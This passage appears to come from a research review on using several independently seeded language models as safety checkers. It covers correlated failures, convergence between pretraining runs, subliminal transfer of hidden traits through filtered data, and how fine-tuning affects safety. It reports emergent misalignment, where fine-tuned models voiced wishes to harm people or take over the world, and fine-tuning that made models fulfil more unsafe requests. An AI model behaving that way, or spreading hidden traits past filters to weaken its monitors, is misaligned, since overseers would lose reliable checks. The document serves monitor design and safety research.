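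In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026), the runs fall into two separate groups. One experiment trained small language models to turn statements into questions. In every training example, a simple rule based on word order gave the same result as the correct rule based on sentence structure. The two rules give different questions for a sentence such as "the dog that has barked can swim". The correct question begins with "can", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb will begin with "has".

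Zhao and colleagues trained 80 seeds of each version. Most of the six-layer models got every such sentence right, while some got every one wrong. A dip test, which checks whether a set of scores has more than one peak, confirmed the split. Here, a few test sentences are enough to identify which rule a run learned. Other sentences in the training data affected how likely a run was to learn the correct rule, but some runs learned the wrong one even with the most favourable mixture.

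But two groups of scores don't always mean two rules. Zhao and colleagues also reset the last layers of Qwen2.5, an open-weight language model, and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. In the 0.5-billion-parameter version, one group of runs scored close to zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, and a checker with that problem adds nothing to an ensemble. The 1.5-billion-parameter version had no such group.

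Such gaps seem to shrink as models grow. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence. At each size from 160 million parameters up, all ten seeds learned to do so, though at different points in training. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) similarly found consistent results across seeds on an easy rule but not on one near the limit of what the models could learn. Seeds of today's much larger models may therefore differ little in basic skills. They could still differ in which of several competing rules they learn. In the question task, Zhao and colleagues' three-layer models formed a single group at about 70%, and the clean split appeared only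 in the larger models.

Ordinary scores, such as pretraining loss, may not show which run has learned something better. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models on statements about the positions of cities, such as the distance between two of them. They fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between cities within the Americas or within the rest of the world, then tested it on angles that involved both regions. The pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the mixed angles ranged from 7% to 50%. Only three runs reached 40%, and 216 did no better than models that hadn't generalised at all. The 10% of runs with the lowest loss included two of the 15 most accurate runs, about as many as a random 10% would.

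Yang and Park then tried to transfer a good run's ability to a bad one. Training the bad run to imitate the good run's outputs raised the two runs' agreement on ordinary text from 81% to about 84%, but the bad run's accuracy on the mixed angles stayed at 7%. Training it to copy the good run's internal representation of the cities raised accuracy to 28%, and to 27% for a second bad run. The models' outputs on ordinary text thus gave little sign of an important difference in what they had learned.

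### Checkers that disagree often but fail together

Frequent disagreement can mislead as much as frequent agreement. Suppose two checkers give yes-or-no verdicts on 1,000 inputs. They disagree on 200 borderline inputs, where each is right half the time. Both miss all 40 inputs that would cause serious harm, and both are right on the remaining 760. Disagreement on 20% of inputs makes them look like a useful pair, but adding the second checker prevents none of the serious harm.

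A raw agreement rate says little, because accurate models agree often just by both being right. Goel and colleagues point out that two independent models with 90% accuracy will both be right on 81% of inputs. Error consistency, a measure from *Beyond accuracy* (2020), corrects for this:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of inputs on which the models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. With accuracies a₁ and a₂, c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). A κ of 0 means the models overlap no more than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they always succeed and fail together.

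Each checker in the example is wrong on 140 inputs, so its accuracy is 86% and c_exp = 0.759. With c_obs = 0.80, κ is 0.17. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) showed in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, for two equally accurate models, κ is the share of results the second would have to copy from the first, producing the rest independently, to give the same overlap. Here that share is 17%, so the checkers look fairly independent. Even the corrected measure hides the problem, because the scattered disagreements lower κ and largely offset the shared failures.

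A permutation test shows more clearly whether two checkers' errors are linked. It shuffles one checker's list of right and wrong results among the inputs, counts the errors the two lists now share, and repeats this thousands of times. Shuffling preserves each checker's accuracy but breaks any link between the two. In the example, it would produce about 20 shared errors on average, and usually between 12 and 27. The actual number is 40, so the checkers clearly fail together more often than chance would explain. The test doesn't show which inputs are responsible.

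Counting failures separately for each class of input does show this:

| Inputs | Number | Errors by each checker | Shared errors | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | 40 | 40 | 40 | undefined |
| Everything else | 960 | 100 | 0 | −0.12 |
| All inputs | 1,000 | 140 | 40 | 0.17 |

κ is undefined for the serious inputs. Both checkers are always wrong on them, so c_exp is 1 and the formula divides by zero. The joint miss rate can still be calculated, and it is 100%.

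Real systems can come fairly close to this example. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports fine-tuning a model with three new seeds at several training-set sizes. Two seeds had identical scores but disagreed on 17 items. Yet all three seeds missed the same 18 items at every size compared. The system entered in the contest also missed those 18, which made up about half of its 35 errors. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT runs were all wrong on 526 of the 9,815 examples in the standard test. That is about a third of a typical run's errors, though some of those examples probably had incorrect labels.

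The same kind of baseline works for many runs at once. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) trained 27 copies of an ImageNet classifier and calculated the share of copies that classified each image correctly. If the copies had the same accuracy but made unrelated errors, most images would have similar shares. Instead, the shares clustered near 0 and 1, because the copies mostly succeeded and failed on the same images. The copies agreed less on images that looked less like the training data, though still more than they would by chance.

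This is compatible with Jordan's independent errors. In Jordan's account, an error on one image doesn't affect the chance of an error on another, but each image has its own error rate εᵢ, which is the same for every run. For k runs picked at random, the joint miss rate is the average of εᵢᵏ over the images. Three runs will all miss an image with an error rate of 0.3 only 2.7% of the time, but they will always miss one with an error rate of 1.

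Researchers comparing models often want to remove this effect of difficulty. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, argues that independence is the wrong baseline for comparing different models, since differences in skill alone will make questions seem related. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 language models. For each pair, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two models would choose the same wrong answer to a question, then counted only the pair's shared wrong answers above that estimate.

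That correction is appropriate for testing whether two models have something special in common, but not for an operator, who is harmed by a shared failure even if every other model would have failed too. In the example of the two checkers, shuffling results only within each class would give about 50 shared errors on average. The pair actually shares 40, so it would look more diverse than chance even though it misses every serious input.

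Tieman and Markou's results also suggest that differences in the meaning of models' answers poorly predict differences in how the models fail. Pairs whose answers to open-ended prompts differed most in meaning had almost the same excess of shared errors as the most similar pairs (0.139 against 0.141, where 0 is chance). A measure based on how well a compression program can shrink two models' answers together was a better predictor, with an excess of 0.086 for the pairs that differed most and 0.167 for those that differed least.

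The test itself can also create apparent classes of failure. Ali gave 24 models the same multiple-choice questions and found groups of questions that the models tended to get right or wrong together. When Ali moved the answers to different letters, the largest pattern followed the letters rather than the questions. That pattern depended mainly on one small model, which answered "A" 81% of the time. Moving the answers around is therefore a sensible check before concluding that two models know different things.

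All these measurements require a test set that produces enough failures. According to Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for κ can still be 0.2 wide with 400 inputs, and a test set may contain far fewer dangerous inputs than that. If two checkers share no misses on 60 dangerous inputs, their joint miss rate on such inputs could still be nearly 5%.

### How many runs it takes to find a rare rule

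If a share p of runs learns some rule, the chance that at least one of n runs learns it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p when p is small

The table applies this to Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents, which took 40 GPU-minutes each, and to the 7-billion-parameter pretraining runs that Chang and colleagues cite, which took roughly 15,000 GPU-hours each.

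| Share of runs with the rule | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | GPU-hours, maze agents | GPU-hours, 7-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 19 | 435,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 199 | 4.5 million |
| 1 in 500 | 1,497 | 998 | 22.5 million |

A developer with ten pretraining runs has a 95% chance of seeing a rule only if at least 26% of runs learn it. Yang and Park's best group made up 3 of 278 runs, so someone who trained only ten of their models would have had about a 90% chance of missing it. Even with enough runs, the developer has to test them on the right inputs. The unusual maze agent stood out when it had to choose between a white gem and a yellow line, a comparison few people would think to make.

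An operator can be protected from a rare rule without finding it. If 1 in 500 runs learns a dangerous rule, the chance that at least one of three checkers has it is about 0.6%, but the chance that all three have it is 1 in 125 million. Extra seeds are therefore a good defence against a run that happens to learn such a rule, as long as a flag from any one checker is enough to raise the alarm.

Extra runs help much less when most runs learn the bad rule. If nine in ten runs learn it, there is a 73% chance that three checkers all have it, and the operator needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of including at least one without it. All 100 BERT runs failed on the passive sentences, so the share of runs without that flaw is probably below 3% and may be zero.

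## Separate pretraining runs: how alike language models become

Using the same recipe makes separately pretrained models alike on most of the measures researchers use, though they still answer many individual questions differently. Separate pretraining is the most expensive of the three options, and it ought to produce the most variety because the models share only their recipe.

Few groups can afford to pretrain one language model many times, so most of the evidence comes from a few public sets of runs. An early set, the MultiBERTs (2022), contains 25 BERT models pretrained with different seeds. All are the same size, and only five come with checkpoints saved partway through training. Researchers have also used several pretraining seeds to build reward models, which score other models' answers.

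*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 new runs to the Pythia family, with nine seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Including the original models, there are ten runs per size. Every run used the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mostly English text. The seed determined the starting weights and how the documents were shuffled and packed together.

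### Similar scores, different answers

Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was consistent across seeds at nearly every model size. Van der Wal and colleagues also trained small classifiers to read grammatical and semantic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal activations, and these classifiers worked about equally well for every seed. At most sizes, the runs also went through the phases of training at about the same steps.

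Only two of the 50 runs had final accuracies more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were 410-million-parameter models whose training loss had suddenly spiked. Their weight statistics diverged from those of the other runs long before their scores fell, but predicting a run's final accuracy reliably took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so stopping such a run early would save little computation. Two outliers in 50 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The outliers were worse models, like the unstable BERT-large runs that Jordan studied, and nothing suggests that they correctly answered questions the other runs got wrong.

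Runs with equal scores still often disagreed. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which has the same form as error consistency but compares the runs' answers rather than whether they are right. Agreement with the original run peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, probably because all the models were still defaulting to the same wrong answers. It then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there.

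On questions with four options, where chance agreement is about 25%, a κ of 0.5 means two runs give the same answer 62.5% of the time. They differ on the other 37.5%, and by the same reasoning as for the ObjectNet images, the second run can be right where the first is wrong on at most half of those, or about 19% of all questions. The real figure is probably well below that, because these weak models did no better than chance on the harder tests, so many of their disagreements must be between two guesses.

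Scores on tests of gender bias also varied widely between seeds, as they had between D'Amour and colleagues' BERT runs. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the tests are unreliable and that the models' biases differ less than the scores do.

Evidence from larger models is sparse. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average test scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model. Their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. Average scores therefore seem to vary little between seeds even well above 410 million parameters, but we can't tell from the averages whether the runs fail on the same questions.

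### Comparing predictions word by word

A multiple-choice answer reveals only which option a model ranks first. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full set of probabilities that each run gives to the possible next tokens. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₛ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)]

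Here p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that two runs give to token s after the same text, and the sum covers every possible token. The divergence is zero if the two runs give identical probabilities, and it grows as they move apart. Suppose one run gives two candidate words 50% each and another gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.74 bits from the first run to the second and 0.53 bits in the other direction. Fehlauer and colleagues define convergence as the average divergence over pairs of runs, with a minus sign so that higher values mean more similar runs:

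conv = −E[KL(p ‖ q)]

They preferred this to a correlation between the runs' predictions, which can be misleading. For example, two untrained models both give nearly equal probabilities to all tokens, so their predictions are almost identical. But the tiny remaining differences are random, so the correlation is close to zero.

They applied the measure to five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each size, on 4,662 tokens of held-out text, and found four phases.

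| Training steps | What the models predict | Similarity between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | All tokens about equally likely | Roughly constant |
| 16 to 256 | Common words more likely, whatever the context | Rises sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Words that depend on the context | Falls sharply |
| 2,000 onwards | The same, with growing accuracy | Rises slowly, mainly in larger models |

In the second phase the models learn word frequencies, which are the same in every run's data. They diverge in the third because each begins to use context in its own way. Their average loss keeps falling throughout, so the models get better at predicting the text even as they become less alike. The fourth phase begins at about the time the models form induction heads, components that help them continue a repeated sequence. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may also stabilise training,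 though the timing alone doesn't establish that.

The larger models reconverged faster. The smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started, which suggests that a model needs a certain size to learn stable predictions. Larger models probably reconverge faster because all runs have the same target, the true probabilities of the training text, and a larger network can get closer to it, which leaves less room for two runs to differ. The 410-million-parameter comparison included one of the two outlier runs, so it may understate how similar normal runs of that size become.

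The runs' predictions of common words stabilised early, but on rare words the runs ended training further apart than they had begun. Predictions also varied more for nouns, verbs and adjectives than for function words such as "the" and "of". A token that appears once per million training tokens contributes only about a millionth of the total loss, so training does little to correct a run that handles it oddly. Each run also sees few examples from which to learn when a rare word fits.

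The same four phases appeared in a test of whether models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The MultiBERTs showed only the last two phases, because their checkpoints start too late to show the first two.

The main comparison used only text from the same source as the training data. The explanation for why larger models reconverge applies only where that data determines the answer, so it does not show that they would agree out of distribution. An unusual attack on a safety checker is probably more like a rare word than a common one, so there is some hope that separately pretrained checkers would respond to it differently.

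### Why larger models might be more alike

There is also a theoretical argument that larger models differ less. It begins with a standard way of splitting up a model's expected squared error on an input x:

E[(f(x) − y)²] = (E[f(x)] − f*(x))² + Var[f(x)] + noise

Here f(x) is the output of a randomly chosen run, y is the observed answer and f*(x) is the best possible prediction. The first term is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging over all possible runs. The second is the variance, or how widely runs scatter around that average. The expected squared difference between two independent runs is twice the variance, so when the variance is small, the runs are similar.

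Theoretical and experimental work from 2020 onwards found that variance often rises with a network's size only until the network is just large enough to fit its training data exactly, then falls. Statisticians had long expected variance to keep growing, since a flexible model can fit the quirks of its training data. Adlam and Pennington (2020) separated the variance by source and found that, in large networks, the part due to the sample of training data levelled off, while the part due to the starting weights, which a new seed changes, kept falling.

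The second part of the argument is that a network with randomly chosen weights computes simple functions far more often than complicated ones. Training has to find a function that fits the data, and if most of the available ones are simple, runs with different seeds should tend to find similar ones. Hubinger gave a related reason for expecting AI systems to end up with similar wrong goals.

A small average variance can still hide rare differences that matter. If each run outputs a verdict of 0 or 1, the variance is 0.25 on inputs where half of all runs output 1. An average variance of 0.001 could therefore mean that the runs agree on 99.6% of inputs and split evenly on the other 0.4%. For a checker, that 0.4% might include the attacks that matter most. An operator with several checkers would benefit from the split, but a single run would have only an even chance of giving the right verdict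 on each of those inputs.

The theory also covers much simpler settings than language modelling. Much of it concerns shallow networks trained to minimise squared error, in the limit where the numbers of examples and features both grow without bound in a fixed ratio. In one such analysis, variance fell with size only when that ratio was below a threshold, and otherwise kept rising. The decline begins once a network can fit all its training data exactly. Language models typically see most of their text only once or a few times and never fit it exactly, so it isn't clear that the result applies to them. A preference for simple functions narrows the range of functions a network might learn but doesn't reduce it to one, since two equally simple rules may both fit the data, as in Zhao and colleagues' question task.

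The reconvergence of the larger Pythia models is still evidence for the conclusion, even if the theory doesn't fully explain it. If the conclusion holds for frontier models, changing the seed is a less useful source of diversity for them. Averaging K runs divides the variance by K but leaves the bias unchanged. As the variance shrinks, more of the remaining error is common to every run, so adding a second seed corrects less of it. Low variance also doesn't mean that the runs are right, as the earlier classifier with unequal features showed.

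### Whether the models differ inside

Two models could give similar answers for different reasons, and might then give different answers on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers have therefore looked for matching parts inside separately trained models.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five training runs of GPT-2, an early language model, with different random seeds. They recorded how strongly every neuron responded to each of 100 million tokens, then searched the other four runs for the neuron whose responses correlated most closely with its own. As a baseline, they repeated the search with random mixtures of neurons. In the medium-sized model, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) had a correlation more than 0.5 above the baseline. In the small model, 4.2% did.

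The few matching neurons seem to be important. Most have a clear role, such as responding to text about medicine, and *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that disabling such neurons significantly worsened the models' predictions. Some larger structures also recur. According to *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), components that attend to the previous token appeared at roughly the same point in training in every seed of the smallest Pythia model. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes very similar large-scale organisation in four seeds of another small model, along with some differences that it did not investigate.

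The other 95% or more of neurons may still carry the same information across models. One map of a town might give each building's position as distances north and east, and another as distances northeast and southeast. Both locate every building, though no coordinate on one matches a coordinate on the other. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work on image models which found that networks with different seeds represented the same information along different directions. The mismatch between neurons is a real difference between the models, but it may have little effect on what they do.

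Researchers often try to get around this with sparse autoencoders, which are smaller networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can understand, such as a legal citation. Even if two models yielded different features, they might not process text differently.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) shows why that conclusion would be premature. Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the autoencoder's seed. Two autoencoders for Pythia-160M had 42% of their features in common, and two for Llama 3 8B, a larger open-weight model, had 30%. Since each pair was trained on the same model, the mismatch must have come from the autoencoders. In an earlier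 blog post on this work, the research group EleutherAI attributes it to the autoencoder's training objective, which has many solutions that are about equally good.

Most of this variation seems unimportant. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, a higher rate than Paulo and Belrose found, probably partly because the lists of features were shorter. The features that almost never reappeared tended to respond to details such as punctuation and fragments of words. Removing these unstable features hardly affected the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones. As a group, the unstable features also covered much the same directions in every autoencoder, like the two sets of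 map coordinates.

Transcoders, related tools that approximate one layer's computation, have the same problem. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), a transcoder with a million features shared about 22,000 of them with another that differed only in its seed.

A fair comparison between two models therefore needs a baseline from within one model. If two autoencoders trained on the same model share 42% of their features, a match of around 42% between two models would not indicate that the models differ. Even a match well below the baseline would not show that the models behave differently on the inputs that matter. Internal differences do sometimes matter, as in Yang and Park's experiment with cities.

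### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning offers another way to test how closely two models are related. In the original experiment, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, for example with a prompt saying that it loves owls. The teacher then wrote thousands of lists of numbers, and the researchers discarded anything that could refer to owls. A "student" model trained on these lists often started naming the owl as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that the effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in some small open-weight models.

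Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models with different starting weights, and their mathematical analysis suggests why. Suppose the student has weights θ, and the teacher is the same model after a small change Δ. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

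Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any data, even lists of numbers, moves the student towards the teacher's weights or leaves it no further away in that direction. The argument fails if the models started from different weights, because the gap between them is then not the small change Δ that carries the trait.

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) proposed that meaningless connections in the weights carry the trait. For example, a model might, by accident, write slightly more sevens when prompted about owls. If a student has the same accidental connection, training it on those sevens can also move it toward owls. When Hadley and Gultepe added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student, which creates more such connections, transfer became 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3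 times stronger in another. On this account, teacher and student must share their starting weights for the trait to transfer.

Tang, Anand and Paulo showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) that this requirement is too strict. They fine-tuned teachers from Pythia-160M and related models to prefer one animal, then trained students on numbers the teachers generated, using many different settings. They trained control students on numbers from models without the preference. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student for the same pair of models. The median increase, in percentage points, covers only those successful runs.

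| Pythia teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Chance can't explain the results even in the last row, where 5,010 runs beat every control. Randomly relabelling the runs produced more than 586 such runs only 5% of the time. But the typical effect was very small, and many of the strongest results between different models came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting text in general. A few runs still gained a lot, including one that rose by 61 points despite different starting weights and data order.

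Starting weights matter more than data order here, which is an exception to the finding that the source of the randomness hardly affects how much two runs differ. Two runs may disagree equally often whichever source varies, yet share more accidental connections if they began with the same weights. This isn't a general rule. In the OLMo family, transfer was again strongest within a single model, but models trained on different text gained no detectable advantage from sharing starting weights.

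Tang and colleagues also found a fault in three PolyPythias models released alongside the main runs. These "weight-seed" versions of Pythia-160M were meant to have new starting weights and the original data order, but their saved weights show that they were reset to the original model's starting weights at the first step. The three main runs that Tang and colleagues checked do have different starting weights, so the fault doesn't undermine the results on agreement and convergence. But a study that used the weight-seed models would not have measured the effect of starting weights. Tang and colleagues trained replacements, along with a repeat of the original model using its original seed. Transfer between that repeat and the original was only about as strong as between models with different data orders, which fits Chang and colleagues' finding that repeating a seed does not reproduce the model.

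A new pretraining seed gives much less protection against picking up a teacher's preference when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of its finished text. In a second set of experiments, the student wrote the text itself and adjusted its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. The preference then passed between models with different starting weights, data orders and training text, and transfer was not consistently stronger when teacher and student were the same model. This is probably because the probabilities directly reveal the trait. A teacher that favours bears gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability in many places, even if the word never appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the comparison, transfer dropped sharply.

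Fine-tuning several checkers from one base model is the cheapest arrangement for an operator, but also the one most exposed to flaws spreading between them. It corresponds to the first row of the table. If one checker trains on another's output, a flaw could spread even after a filter has removed every visible trace of it. The same could happen if a checker trains on text from the model it is supposed to watch and both come from the same base model. Separate pretraining makes this kind of spread through ordinary text much weaker, at least for the preferences for animals, trees and colours that Tang and colleagues tested. Whether a tendency to overlook dangerous actions would spread in the same way is unknown. Either way, an operator who wants the checkers to stay different should avoid training them on each other's outputs, and especially on each other's probabilities.

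## Fine-tuning runs and prompts on one base model

Fine-tuning runs from one base model start with identical weights, so they all start with whatever flaws the base model has. A second run helps an operator only if it produces a model that behaves differently from the first.

A new seed or new data could make fine-tuned versions of one base model differ. The seed changes only a run's random choices, while new data changes the training recipe by altering what training rewards. Someone also has to collect or write the new data. Several of the best-known safety results on differently fine-tuned models come from changed data, so they apply to seeds only indirectly.

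Adapters show how little a seed changes at first. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to build one, developers freeze each of the base model's weight matrices, W₀, and train two thin matrices, A and B, whose product they add to it:

W = W₀ + AB

If W₀ has 5,120 rows and columns and the inner dimension of A and B is 32, the adapter has about 328,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 26 million in W₀. Either A or B normally starts at zero, so AB is zero and every run at first behaves exactly like the base model. The other matrix starts with random values, which affect the direction the run takes.

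Changing only the random seed of a fine-tuning run can have a visible effect. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three runs that taught a model to reason in Greek differed only in seed. All three reasoned in Greek at similar length, but they scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The weakest run failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. In one comparison, a model recognised 84.7% of true statements as true with one seed but only 17.3% with a new one, because it answered "unknown" instead.

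These differences would be of little use in a checker. A run that doesn't follow the answer format is worse, and one that shifts from "dangerous" to "unsure" has mostly changed its threshold, which an operator can adjust with a single model.

### Averaging the weights of two runs

McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs did differ in how far they relied on word overlap, but it took specially written sentences to show it. Linear mode connectivity is a way of comparing two models that needs no such sentences. It mixes their weights, θ_A and θ_B, in varying proportions:

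θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

With α = 0.5, this is the plain average. The barrier between the models is the most that the loss L, measured on ordinary data, rises above the level expected from the two endpoints:

barrier = max over α of [L(θ_α) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B)]

If two models each have a loss of 0.4 and the average of their weights gives a model with a loss of 0.9, the loss barrier between them is at least 0.5. If there is no barrier, the models are linearly connected and lie in the same low-loss region, or basin. According to *Model Merging* (2026), runs that start from the same weights settle into a basin early in training.

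Two models can behave identically and still have a barrier between them. Suppose a tiny network outputs u × v × x, and the right answer is x. Setting (u, v) to (1, 1) or (−1, −1) gives perfect answers, but the average of the two, (0, 0), outputs zero for every input. Independently trained networks often have such harmless barriers between them because equivalent neurons end up in different places. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) explains that a straight low-loss path typically needs either a shared early stretch of training or a rearrangement of one model's neurons to match the other's. Fine-tuning runs share all of pretraining, so a barrier between them is better evidence that they behave differently.

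Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, applied the method to McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs and to BERT runs on two other tasks. There were large barriers between some pairs of runs, and rearranged neurons did not seem to explain them. On each task the runs fell into two groups, with low barriers within each group and high barriers between the groups. The table gives each group's average score, where 1 is perfect. Scoring differs by task, so scores are comparable only within a row.

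| Task | Ordinary test, larger group | Ordinary test, smaller group | Unfamiliar test, larger group | Unfamiliar test, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.844 | 0.839 | 0.301 | 0.096 |
| Are two questions duplicates? | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| Is a sentence acceptable English? | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The first task gives the clearest evidence of different rules. The 12 runs in the smaller group treated a sentence more or less as an unordered bag of words, while the other 88 made some use of its structure. But the smaller group tended to do better on a different trap, in which a sentence contains a complete clause that it doesn't imply. For example, "if the pilot slept, the nurse left" doesn't imply "the pilot slept". Each group could therefore catch some errors that the other made.

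The evidence is weaker on the other tasks. The duplicate-question groups differed only slightly on unfamiliar data, and the smaller group on the grammar task was a single run out of 48, although that run generalised best. Group membership was also partly a matter of degree, since runs near the boundary behaved a little like the other group. Runs near the centre of a group became more firmly part of it as training went on.

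A developer who does only a few fine-tuning runs may miss one of the two rules. If 12% of runs land in the smaller group, two runs picked at random come from different groups about 21% of the time, and a developer needs 24 runs for a 95% chance of including at least one from the smaller group. Comparing the weights takes fairly little compute. Juneja and colleagues used 114 GPU-hours to compare every pair in a set of 100 runs, while fine-tuning the 100 duplicate-question models took about 500 GPU-hours.

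The two groups also differ in only part of the network. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, joined the early layers of one BERT run to the later layers of another. Accuracy barely fell until the first run supplied more than about 75% of the layers. Past that point, it fell sharply if the runs came from different groups, but hardly at all if they came from the same one. The early layers seem to represent a sentence in much the same way in both groups, while the later layers use that representation differently. If the early layers lose some information, a new fine-tuning seed probably won't restore it.

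### Whether longer pretraining makes the runs more alike

Juneja and colleagues repeated the sentence task with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Its fine-tuning runs did better than BERT's on the word-overlap traps and did not fall into clear groups.

The Alignment Forum post *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* argues from this result that, in general, one set of features is likely to stand out as the most useful for the new task after long pretraining, so every fine-tuning run will use it. After shorter pretraining, several sets may be about equally useful, and which one a run uses depends on chance. The post also cites experiments in which fine-tuning runs from later checkpoints of a RoBERTa model were better connected, though it notes that each experiment trained only one pair of models.

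The RoBERTa result is weaker than the post suggests. Juneja and colleagues measured barriers between RoBERTa runs that were about as large as those between BERT runs, although the post treats the RoBERTa runs as linearly connected. The barriers did not separate the RoBERTa runs into two groups, so these runs may differ in many small ways instead of one large one. RoBERTa's training objective and settings also differ slightly from BERT's, so the length of pretraining may not be the reason its runs don't form two groups.

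The argument's prediction for current models is also unclear. According to the post, the largest language models of its time were undertrained because they saw their data only once, so their fine-tuning runs should vary. The post predicted less variety from models trained on more text for their size, and developers have since moved towards training models that way. It is reasonable to expect some loss of variety, but a proper test would fine-tune many runs from successive checkpoints of one base model and count the errors the runs share.

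Developers can also reduce variety unintentionally. One method trains the new final layer alone before fine-tuning the rest of the network, to avoid distorting the base model's features. This first stage has no separate basins, so every run starts the main stage from nearly the same point. When Juneja and colleagues used this method, the barriers shrank and most of the grouping disappeared.

### How seeds affect safety

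In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open-weight models on two sets of harmless instructions, with five seeds for each combination. They saved the model after each of five passes through the data and gave each saved version 440 unsafe requests. The harmfulness score is the share of requests the model fulfilled.

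In one setting, runs that differed only in seed scored 0.73 and 0.82, a gap of about 40 requests. Some of that gap may be luck, because the models' wording was partly random and this was the widest gap among many settings. But fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every setting, whatever the seed. The scores also limit how different the runs can be, because runs that fulfil 73% and 82% of the requests must overlap on at least 55% of them.

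Changing the data had a more reliable effect. When Fraser and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the human-written answers with the model's own, the fine-tuned models were much less harmful.

Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open-weight models in the same way, with two seeds each. Every model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another model rated the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower a model scored after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. An asterisk marks a statistically significant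 difference.

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
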